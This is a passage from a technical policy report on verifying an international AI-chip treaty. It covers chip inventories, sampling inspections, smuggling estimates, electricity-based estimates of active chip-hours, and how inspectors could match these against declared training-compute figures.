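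Memory records offer a second check. If each chip has one die and six memory stacks, the declared output needs 2.34 million stacks and the true output needs 2.52 million. Another company, often in another country, supplies the stacks and would have to falsify its own sales records to hide the extra 180,000. The packaging plant could claim that the extra stacks went into chips that failed their final test, but this would imply a failure rate of about 7%, and inspectors could ask to see the 30,000 failed chips.

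Dies are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes during processing. An inspector could require the fab to keep its rejects, so that usable and failed dies have to add up to 600,000. Inspectors could then retest a sample of the rejects to settle the remaining doubt about whether they really don't work.

Even honest declarations can fail to balance because of timing. Wafers spend months in production, so the dies a fab starts in one quarter become chips in another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip numbers from public data, explains in its *AI chip components documentation* that it assigns memory and other parts to the quarter in which chipmakers used them, because comparing supply with the finished chips sold in the same quarter would create false gaps. To avoid such gaps, a treaty inspector would need a count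 of unfinished wafers and unused memory at the start and end of each period.

Once a chip has passed its tests and has a serial number, it can be accounted for as an individual item. Every packaged chip should be in the manufacturer's stock, in transit or with a buyer, and every chip sold should be in a server, be in a storeroom or have a certificate of destruction. Shavit proposes an unbroken chain of custody from the fab to the final owner, in which whoever last held a missing chip is responsible for it. A shared directory would list each chip's owner, and owners would update it after a sale or breakage.

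Baker describes several ways to hide chip production from these accounts: under-reporting the output of declared machines, running extra machines in a concealed room, or operating a fab at an undeclared site. Instruments on the machines could detect under-reporting, and inspections that compare the building with its plans could reveal a concealed room. Finding a secret fab would depend more on satellites, intelligence and equipment suppliers' sales records. The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest banning the production of new AI chips altogether if such monitoring proved impossible. A ban would set the production term to zero, but it would give up the benefits of new chips in permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to check that fabs complied.

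### When sender and receiver disagree

Numbered chips can be counted exactly, so measurement error can't explain a difference between the sender's and buyer's records, as it can for plutonium. If the sender records 1,000 chips and the buyer records 990, then ten chips are late, somebody took them, or somebody made a clerical error.

A storage site could abuse reporting delays by claiming that any missing chip left yesterday. Baker therefore suggests that sites hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that inspectors have time to ask to see any chip on the list.

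Existing trade already shows large differences between chip imports and inventories. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors from 2023 to November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as allegedly missing, but allows that none of them may have reached China.

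Customs figures show a similar gap between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is weaker evidence of smuggling than missing serial numbers would be, because two countries' customs officials can value or classify the same goods differently, and many servers contain no AI chips.

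American export controls do not require anyone to close these gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so. As a result, investigators tend to find diversions late. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips through mobile networks, notes that investigators in this and similar cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

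### Checking a declared inventory by sampling

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip to test a site's list. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 entries at the example site are false, because the operator has moved those chips elsewhere. A randomly chosen entry then has a 99% chance of being genuine, and the chance that n random entries are all genuine is about 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, that figure has to fall to 5%:

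n = log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298

In general, the number of checks needed is n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N), where p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of false entries and N is the length of the list. Baker uses this formula, which assumes independent draws, so the inspector may pick the same chip twice. An inspector who avoids repeats has a very slightly better chance of detection, and 298 checks are enough.

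The number of checks needed depends much more on the share of false entries than on the length of the list. If 1% of the hypothetical state's 1.5 million entries were false, about 300 checks would again be enough. If the state had moved only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need about 4,500 checks.

Even at an honest site, some entries may be wrong because a technician swapped a chip and forgot to record it. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, 298 checks have about a 26% chance of finding at least one error. Inspectors would have to let the operator try to locate the missing chip before treating it as diverted.

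Sampling from the list also can't reveal a chip that was never on it, so Baker proposes that inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, pick some, and look for their serial numbers in the declaration. Inspectors would also check rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and watch the exits so that nobody could remove a rack during the visit.

Shavit applied sampling to a different question, namely how many chips an inspector must examine to find one that took part in a forbidden training run. Under that proposal, chips save occasional fingerprints of the model weights in their memory. The number of chips to examine in each monitoring period is

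s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the declaring party owns. Each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average, and inspectors return every Tₘ days. H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, so dividing it by C gives their share of the stock. The exponential term allows for chips that took part but happened to save no fingerprint.

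At the example site, a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model trained with 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need at least 987 chips, almost 1% of the site, to finish in 30 days. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips would save at least one during the run. A 90% chance of detecting the run would then require about 245 chip checks a month, or nearly 3,000 a year. Shavit's figure for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy about half the site, is 60 checks a year. Fingerprints saved before a run crosses the legal limit are not evidence of a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

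A government could split a training run among several companies so that none uses enough chips to stand out. To address this, Shavit proposes sampling from the world's whole stock of chips as if it had a single owner. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

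Inspectors' workload grows with the stock of chips and shrinks as the size of the training run they must detect increases. Enforcing Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the run size in Shavit's calculation, would take roughly 2,300 inspectors. The world probably passed the assumed stock of 30 million H100-equivalents during 2026. Sampling on this scale would be affordable compared with the cost of the chips, but the comparison with the IAEA no longer holds for a limit that low.

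### The opening stock

Any error in the first chip count carries over into every later balance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating chips at one point in time and then keeping them under observation. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect, especially as training runs can increasingly be split across several sites.

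For the first count, Scher and colleagues describe how authorities might compare owners' registrations with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, interview technicians, pay for information or surrendered chips, and investigate repair shops and the black market. Under the draft's timetable, owners would register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10, those of 100 by day 100 and those of 16 in the second year.

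These deadlines roughly follow the time each cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed: about 12 days for 1,000 chips, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16. The largest clusters are the exception, since 100,000 chips would need less than three hours. States would therefore have to locate those clusters before the treaty took effect, and the draft expects them to start looking in advance.

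Sales records are the best starting point, but the public ones are incomplete. Nvidia does not consistently publish how many chips of each type it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's revenue, which was $102.3 billion for computing products in the year to January 2025, and uses prices and comments in earnings reports to divide it among chip types. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction that removed about 1 million, equivalent to ten example sites, from its estimate of who owned them, because Epoch AI had failed to subtract some of the cloud company Oracle's chips from the total for other owners.

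A treaty inspector could demand the manufacturers' actual records and avoid most of this guesswork. But those records identify the first buyer, and some chips have since moved. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure by blending two calculations:

| Calculation | Starting point | Main adjustment | Median (90% range) |
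|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Indictments and news reports alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing | Allegations may be false, and investigators may have detected only about a quarter of diversions | 530,000 (180,000–1.6 million) |
| Resale | Number of sellers in China multiplied by the volume each sells | Some buyers import chips without using a reseller | 700,000 (230,000–2.3 million) |

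Other estimates are similar. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million, and Scher and colleagues give 100,000 to 1 million H100s without explaining their method. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because ChinaTalk's figure builds on an earlier one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and Epoch AI's resale calculation uses their method and some of their inputs. CNAS (2025) attributes part of the uncertainty to the small budget of the American office that enforces the controls.

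The range of estimates for smuggled chips is very wide for a national account. Epoch AI equates the roughly 300,000 chips in known allegations with a quarter of the computing power that China acquired legally or made itself, which puts that legal and domestic stock at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up 19% of China's total at the low end of the range, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end. The low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 70% of China's total stock on the central estimate. The median is only about 3% of the world's stock, however, so a reasonably accurate global count could still leave one country's opening stock very uncertain.

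China might not hide these chips from a treaty inspector. Selling them is legal there, and their owners might register them if doing so carried no penalty. Inspectors could then match the chips' serial numbers with those of chips that sales records place in Malaysia or Singapore. Keeping accounts for many countries at once helps because exports and imports cancel in the world total, and an unexplained surplus in one country can account for a shortage in another.

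### What the accounts imply about hidden sites

If the hypothetical state cannot find 2,000 of its 1.5 million chips, the explanation could be a hidden data centre, theft, smuggling to another country, unrecorded scrapping or poor bookkeeping. Inspectors would know how many chips to look for and who last held them, but not where they were. Baker notes that missing nuclear material can likewise point to an undeclared plant.

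A balance with nothing missing is harder to interpret. Suppose the same state also had 660,000 chips that it never declared. Both the opening stock and the closing count would omit them, so the books would still balance every year. A balance with nothing missing can rule out a hidden site only if the opening stock was correct and every chip that has since entered the country or left a factory was recorded.

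In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI argues that acting early would make the opening stock reliable enough. It expects parties to locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement begins, leaving an evader little room to put any aside. But if inspectors found 99% of the 1.86 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply for China, they would still miss about 18,600. At an MFU of 50%, those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in about 30 hours. The missed chips would probably include a disproportionate share of those already hidden from customs officials, since these would be the hardest to find.

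MIRI's argument is stronger as a case against delay. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so each year of delay adds more chips to the first count than the year before. Once inspectors track new production, it can no longer add to a hidden stock, whose chips gradually fail or become outdated. Better algorithms would partly offset this decline by making each surviving chip more useful.

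Baker observes that inspectors could draw useful conclusions about hidden plants if they knew that all the uranium from a state's mines was accounted for, but ordinary safeguards agreements exclude accounting at mines. A chip agreement could eventually start its accounts at the fabs, which are far fewer than uranium mines. Inspectors would then have a record of every new chip from the day it was made, and doubt about hidden sites would come mainly from older chips.

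## Checking declared chips and chip-hours against electricity use

A chip count doesn't show how many hours the chips ran, but an inspector can estimate this from a site's electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for AI agreements, five of which would use power monitoring to look for hidden data centres. Auditing a declared site requires finer measurement, because the inspector has to work out how much of the electricity reached the chips.

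### From the site meter to the chips

Suppose the example site draws 1.4 kW per chip when every chip is working, including cooling and everything else on the premises. It then draws 140 MW and uses about 302 GWh in 90 days. A 1% error in total power would be 1.4 MW, the draw of about 1,000 chips.

The 140 MW might divide up like this:

| Use | Power with all chips active |
|---|---|
| Cooling and conversion losses | 20 MW |
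| Networking, storage and other computers | 24 MW |
| Servers that hold the AI chips | 96 MW |

The assumed split fits what researchers have measured. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that AI chips use about 60% of the power in a multi-chip server and 41% of the power in an AI cluster. At the example site, both percentages give about 58 MW for the chips alone.

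Operators express the overhead of cooling and losses as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Here it is 140/120, or 1.17. Real values vary a good deal. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) cites 1.1 for Google's parent company in 2023, while *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry average of 1.58 for 2020.

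The overhead also changes with the weather. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site where Meta runs 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Meta planned for 2.7 MW of computing equipment and 0.3 MW of cooling on each main switchboard, which gives a PUE of about 1.11, but in summer the cooling sometimes needed more than 0.3 MW.

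The inspector and operator also have to agree on what PUE includes. Newkirk and colleagues define it to include power distribution losses, yet in a worked example they add 10% for conversion and switching losses. If that counts the same losses twice, a similar mistake at the example site would cause an error of about 10,000 chips.

With these pieces the inspector can write an energy balance:

E = PUE × [N + A × Pₐ + (H − A) × Pᵢ]

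E is the site's electricity use, N is what networking, storage and other computers use, H is the number of available chip-hours and A is the number of active ones. Pₐ and Pᵢ are the power per chip of an active and an idle server. Solving for A gives:

A = (E/PUE − N − H × Pᵢ) / (Pₐ − Pᵢ)

Suppose the site's meter records 280 GWh over the 90 days. An active server draws 0.96 kW per chip and an idle one 0.225 kW.

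| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide 280 GWh by a PUE of 1.17 | 240 GWh for computing equipment |
| Subtract 24 MW for 2,160 hours | 188 GWh for AI servers |
| Subtract idle power for all 216 million chip-hours | 140 GWh of extra energy for active chips |
| Divide by 0.735 kW, the difference between active and idle | About 190 million active chip-hours |

A 1% error in the 280 GWh would change the estimate by about 3.3 million chip-hours, equal to about 1,500 chips running all quarter. This is more than the 1,000 chips above because an idle chip already draws some power and the network runs regardless. Putting an idle chip to work therefore adds less than 0.9 kW to the site's load, so each megawatt of error could conceal the use of more chips.

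A mistake about cooling would cause a larger error. If the inspector assumed a PUE of 1.10, the same reading would give 210 million active chip-hours instead of 190 million.

### Rated power and actual power

The manufacturer's power rating is the easiest value to find for Pₐ, but it is too high. Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark results from a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud. The data cover nine training jobs on one to 64 servers, each with eight H100s and a rating of 10.2 kW.

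| Condition | Power per server | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test of all processors | 8.4 kW | 82% |
| Training a GPT-3-sized language model, average | 7.7 kW | 75% |
| Training an image classifier in small batches, average | 4.6 kW | 45% |
| Idle | 1.8 kW | 18% |

No job averaged more than 76% of the rating. The example site's active and idle power values come from the language-model and idle rows, divided by eight.

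An inspector who used the rating instead would set Pₐ at 1.275 kW and calculate only 133 million active chip-hours from the 280 GWh. The other 57 million would go uncounted even if no one falsified anything. This error helps a cheating operator because it makes the site look less busy than it is.

Newkirk and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a server's power from the size of the training job. Its energy estimates were off by an average of about 11% for the jobs used to build it and 5% for four held-back jobs, compared with 37% for estimates based on the server's rating. Even a 5% error is too large for tight accounts, because underestimating active power by that much would raise the example site's result from 190 million to 203 million chip-hours. The largest job in the study used only 512 chips, and the researchers warn that much bigger clusters may behave differently.

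Each chip model needs its own figures. For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, Newkirk and colleagues estimate 49 GWh from their formula and 68 GWh from the rating, or 1.13 and 1.57 kW per chip with all overheads. The assumed 1.4 kW lies between the two. Newer chips draw more power. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) derives 1.45 kW per chip for Nvidia's GB200 and 1.66 kW for the GB300 from the design power of a full rack, excluding cooling. Meta's site has a supply of about 1.8 kW per GB200, which also covers cooling and all other equipment.

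### Active, waiting and idle

Lei and colleagues found a common state between active and idle, which the balance has not yet accounted for. They recorded the power and activity of 756 Nvidia chips every second for 31 days in early 2026, on a university cluster that handled training, batch processing and live requests. In this state, which they call execution-idle, a chip has a program loaded and does almost nothing, but its clock keeps running fast and its power stays well above idle. One chip, an L40S, drew about 35 W with no program loaded and about 110 W in execution-idle.

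Among jobs that lasted at least two hours, the time and energy divided as follows:

| State | Share of time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 61% | 83% |
| Execution-idle | 15% | 10% |
| No program running on the chip | 24% | 7% |

These shares imply that a waiting chip drew about half as much power as an active one, and a chip running no program drew about a fifth as much. The energy balance would therefore count an hour of waiting as roughly a third of an active hour, while a cloud company would bill the customer for the full hour. Unless the declaration states which hours it counts, an honest operator's billing records won't match the inspector's estimate.

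The mismatch would be worst at sites that answer users' requests. On the university cluster, chips serving live requests spent 61% of their running time waiting, compared with 12 to 13% for training and batch processing. Academic users may run their chips less efficiently than AI companies do, but when Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns based on commercial services, the chips still waited between 14% and 76% of the time. In a controlled test, power use was still high after 34 minutes of waiting.

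Electricity readings are most conclusive when they are close to zero. As Scher and Thiergart point out, a chip that draws no power can't contribute to a violation. Readings above idle power show that chips were switched on and probably busy, but not how much useful computing they did. Lei and colleagues demonstrated this with a pool of eight chips answering requests for programming help. When they concentrated the requests on fewer chips, the pool did the same work with 56% of the energy, although users waited longer for answers.

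Operators can also change a chip's power without changing its speed much. Ardestani and colleagues found that lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W did not change its memory speed and hardly slowed many matrix multiplications. Meta chose a lower limit so that it could fit more chips into the same power supply. An inspector therefore needs to know the limit in force before choosing a value for active power. Converting energy into a number of operations requires further assumptions about the workload.

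### The missing 28 MW

Suppose the operator of the example site declares only 80,000 chips, but the site still draws 140 MW. At 1.4 kW each, the declared chips account for 112 MW, which leaves 28 MW unexplained.

The worrying explanation is that the site has 20,000 undeclared chips. A separate data centre of that size would be fairly easy to find, since Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW. They note that cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Chips hidden inside a declared data centre would share its cooling equipment, so a satellite image would show nothing unusual.

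The gap could also have innocent explanations. The computing equipment for 80,000 chips would draw 96 MW, so a PUE of 1.46, which is better than the 2020 industry average, would account for the whole gap. If the chips were GB200s, the site's 1.75 kW per chip would be about what Meta provides. The operator might also run many ordinary servers in the same building.

An inspector can settle the first of these with a separate meter on the cooling plant, the second with the serial numbers and the third by walking through the server rooms. The 28 MW is a strong reason to investigate, but a single meter at the site boundary can't show whether it comes from hidden chips or mediocre cooling.

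The meter could also show less electricity use than expected, because chips were idle or because some power bypassed it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for a hidden cable or generator by comparing the meter readings with the capacity of the cooling and electrical equipment and with the heat the site gives off.

### Where to put the meters

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) distinguishes four places to measure a data centre's load: the grid connection, the main switchboard, the rack or server, and the computing equipment's own readings. Besides the trade-off between precision and equipment, an inspector has to consider how much each option reveals about the operator's business. Using the capacities at Meta's site, the example site would need at least the following:

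| Metering point | Number of meters | What the inspector still has to estimate | What the readings reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One or a few | Cooling, losses, networking, storage and other computers | The site's total load |
| Main switchboard | 47 | Networking, storage and other computers, plus cooling unless it has its own meter | The load in each part of a building |
| Power panel | About 610 | Other equipment on the same panel, and fans and ordinary processors in the servers | When groups of racks are busy |
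| Server | 12,500 | Fans, ordinary processors and memory | When each server is busy |
| Chip | 100,000 | Very little | Detailed activity of every chip |

Electricity readings for a whole site are the easiest to obtain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates facility metering as usable now for coarse detection, and Scher and colleagues argue that states could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But a training run that is small compared with the site may not be noticeable in the site's total. Training BLOOM, a large open language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day, or about 0.1% of the example site's consumption.

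At the other extreme, a continuous record of every chip could show a competitor when a company trains its models and for how long. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors read the devices on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could take a random sample of them apart to check for hidden functions.

Power panels look like a good compromise for measuring electricity use. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overestimate consumption, as a precaution against overloading the circuits, so Meta corrects the rack readings with the more accurate sensors on its power panels. An inspector who relied on the rack readings alone would count too many active chip-hours and might accuse an honest operator of underreporting.

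Good meters can add little error of their own. The calibrated meter that Kocher and colleagues attached to a server with four H100s is accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. If meters of this quality covered the whole example site, they would contribute an error of about 100 to 150 chips. However, this meter is a laboratory instrument, and the inspector would still have to estimate the electricity used or lost between the meter and the chips.

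Meters also need to add up energy continuously. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second when thousands of chips finish a training step together, and that this happens every few seconds. A meter that only sampled power every five minutes could catch too many peaks or troughs.

### Readings from the chips themselves

AI chips already have power sensors, which operators can read at no extra cost. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the sensors on more than 70 Nvidia chips against an external meter and found errors of up to 5% in either direction. On the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, the sensor sampled power only 25% of the time. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's readings refresh only about ten times a second, even when the software reports instantaneous values.

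Slow sampling may not matter much for a quarterly balance. Kocher and colleagues compared readings from Nvidia's standard monitoring tool with those from an external meter, and found a correlation of 0.64 over single passes through the training data and 0.99 over whole training runs. Even with a high correlation, all the sensors could share a systematic error, and averaging over 100,000 chips would not remove it.

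Even imperfect sensors could help researchers establish how much power each chip model draws under different kinds of work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports readings taken ten times a second on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, while the chips trained an image generator, fine-tuned a language model and answered requests. Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded computing centres around the world would pool telemetry, which is the chips' own readings of power, clock speed, temperature and other measures, and label each recording with the job that produced it.

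Public computing centres can offer both large clusters and information about what is running on them. AI companies have the largest clusters but probably wouldn't disclose what they were running, and independent researchers, who would share that information, don't have the clusters. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, on which researchers developed the open language model Apertus.

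The proposal's author admits that an operator could falsify such readings. The operator controls the software that reports them, and at present nobody can tell whether a reading has been altered or replayed from an earlier job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reaches a similar view of existing on-chip counters, which chipmakers designed for debugging. The pooled data would also come from volunteers, the operators an inspector has least reason to suspect. The data could still show what normal operation looks like, and an inspector could compare it with readings from a suspect site's outside meters.

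Outside meters would also limit how far an operator could falsify its telemetry. If every chip at the example site reported 10% less power than it used, the reports would fall short of the panel readings by nearly 6 MW. The operator could blame the gap on fans and other parts that the built-in sensors don't cover. In Kocher and colleagues' four-chip server, those parts drew 783 W when idle and 941 W under a stress test. A difference of 158 W per server would amount to about 4 MW across 100,000 chips, enough to hide underreporting of up to 7%. An inspector could reduce how much could be hidden this way by measuring the fans and other parts separately in a random sample of servers.

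## Matching chip-hours to declared training runs

Suppose the electricity readings show 190 million active chip-hours at the example site. The inspector has to work out how many of those hours the declared training runs needed, which depends on each run's size in FLOP and how efficiently the chips carried it out.

### Two ways to calculate the size of a run

An inspector can calculate a run's size from the chips or from the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both calculations to help regulators apply the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It does not represent the Commission's position.

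The hardware calculation is

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

For a dense transformer, a common type of language model, the model calculation is approximately

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token. Processing a token (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count toward the total.

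Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s. Erben and colleagues put the run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the model calculation, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43%. If the chips trained for 70 days at 40%, the hardware calculation gives

16,384 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 6.05 million seconds × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

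The 70 days are assumed for illustration, and an inspector would take the real duration from the site's records. At the MFU that Meta reported, a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 62 to 71 days, so records showing 120 days of training would need an explanation.

The factor of six leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another and needs more computation as texts get longer. A detailed count that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, so the simple formula is about 6% too low. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

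### Comparing the two results

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare them. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Regulators could also make a third estimate from the energy used in training.

Erben and colleagues cite earlier research showing that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Some of the estimates in that research relied partly on guesses. When developers disclosed everything needed, the two methods gave similar results, so an inspector with full records could reasonably expect much closer agreement.

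The tenfold test would catch only gross misreporting. A developer who trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare a model calculation of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, and still pass because the gap would be only about eightfold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reports, because the developer supplies both figures.

The two estimates can also agree trivially, because both rely on the same declared token count. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines MFU as tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations each token requires and divided by the chips' peak speed. If an inspector puts that MFU into the hardware formula, the peak speed and the training time cancel, leaving operations per token times tokens, which is the model calculation. A developer who declared half the true number of tokens would also report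 half the true MFU, and the two estimates would still match. The comparison is informative only if the inspector gets the utilisation from a source that doesn't depend on the declared token count.

A declaration written for the AI Act would also leave some chip-hours unaccounted for. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving discarded experiments out of a model's compute total, because they don't change the finished model's parameters. Those experiments still use chip-hours, so the operator would have to declare them separately.

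### Three ways to account for chip-hours

The three methods of compute accounting that Baker and colleagues outline all require the inspector to verify the declared work first.

| Method | What the inspector measures | How much the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient execution | Active chip-hours | Declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed MFU) |
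| B: estimate operations from power | Hardware operations, including repeated ones | Declared model operations × permitted ratio of HFU to MFU |
| C: match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose signature fits a verified workload |

**Method A** is the simplest. If the inspector assumes an MFU of 50%, the earlier run of 1.94 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the example site accounts for 108 million chip-hours. The inspector assumes a high MFU so that the developer cannot gain spare hours by training more efficiently than expected.

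This method needs a reliable figure for the chips' peak speed. A chipmaker from the same country as the operator might understate it, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known chip models, or taking some apart layer by layer and scanning them. The inspector also needs to know the highest MFU the developer could have achieved. Results from similar clusters give a rough estimate and theoretical models give a more precise one, but the uncertainty may remain large.

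Honest developers with less efficient software would have trouble under method A. Inspectors could help them reach the assumed MFU. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might pay for this help because it would save them money on computing. A government might still object to improving a rival's AI training.

**Method B** avoids assuming a value for MFU. The inspector measures the chips' power and converts it into operations:

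Hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P is power, and e is the number of operations the chips perform per joule. But e changes with the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

One power reading may therefore fit several kinds of work that involve different numbers of operations. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* covers only work in which arithmetic is the bottleneck, because power is not expected to rise in proportion to MFU when chips are waiting for data from memory. An inspector using method B would need a separate conversion for each kind of work.

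The inspector must also limit how many operations the developer may repeat. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts repeated operations and MFU does not, so the ratio of HFU to MFU shows how much was repeated. The strictest limit is a ratio of one, which allows no repetition.

**Method C** uses patterns over time, such as changes in power or in the data flowing between servers. The inspector runs a declared workload on similar hardware, or models it, to find out what pattern it should produce. Chip-hours that show a different pattern remain unexplained.

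Some workloads have distinctive patterns of power use or chip activity. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a set of problems, and developers then adjust it to favour the answers that scored well. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that generating answers, scoring them, training on them and transferring the updated parameters can draw different amounts of power. *JigsawRL* (2026) describes a regular rise and fall in chip activity when a model works through several rounds of a task. Activity peaks when the chips process new input, drops while they generate a reply, and stops when the model waits for an outside tool.

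These patterns also depend on the length of the answers, which varies with the model and the problems. An inspector would therefore have to accept a range of patterns, and a wider range makes it easier to hide undeclared work. A developer might also find a way to complete the declared job in fewer chip-hours while producing the same pattern. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Why methods A and B conflict for training

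During training, chips normally recalculate some results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, which makes HFU a third higher than MFU.

In that case, the declared run of 1.94 × 10²⁶ FLOP would involve 2.59 × 10²⁶ hardware operations, and a quarter of them would look unexplained under the strictest form of method B. The developer could avoid this by never repeating an operation, but training would then be less efficient, and its MFU could fall below the high value that the inspector assumes under method A. An honest developer might therefore be able to pass either test but not both.

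The inspector could instead permit a ratio of four-thirds, but a developer who avoided repeating operations would then get credit for a third more operations than its run needed.

The conflict doesn't arise for inference, because inference has no backward pass and its HFU normally equals its MFU. Method C can be combined with either of the others. Baker and colleagues suggest pairing it with method A, because a software change that raised MFU above the assumed value might also alter the power pattern.

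### What an error in utilisation does to the balance

Suppose all the chips at the example site are active for the full 90 days, using 216 million chip-hours. The developer declares one run of 3.11 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows the results of method A if the inspector assumes the wrong MFU.

| MFU assumed | MFU achieved | Chip-hours credited | Chip-hours needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
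| 40% | 50% | 216 million | 173 million | 43 million credited but never needed |
| 50% | 40% | 173 million | 216 million | 43 million needed but apparently unexplained |

In the first case, the developer could spend 43 million chip-hours on undeclared work and the balance would still close. At an MFU of 50%, that is enough for about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or two runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B. In the second case, the developer has done nothing wrong but has to explain a gap of the same size.

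A 1% error in the site's electricity reading changes the estimate of active chip-hours by only 3.3 million. When the true MFU is near 50%, an error of one percentage point in MFU changes the estimate of how many chip-hours the declared run should have taken by about the same amount. Better electricity meters would not reduce this second error, because they help measure the hours the chips actually worked.

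### Utilisation in practice

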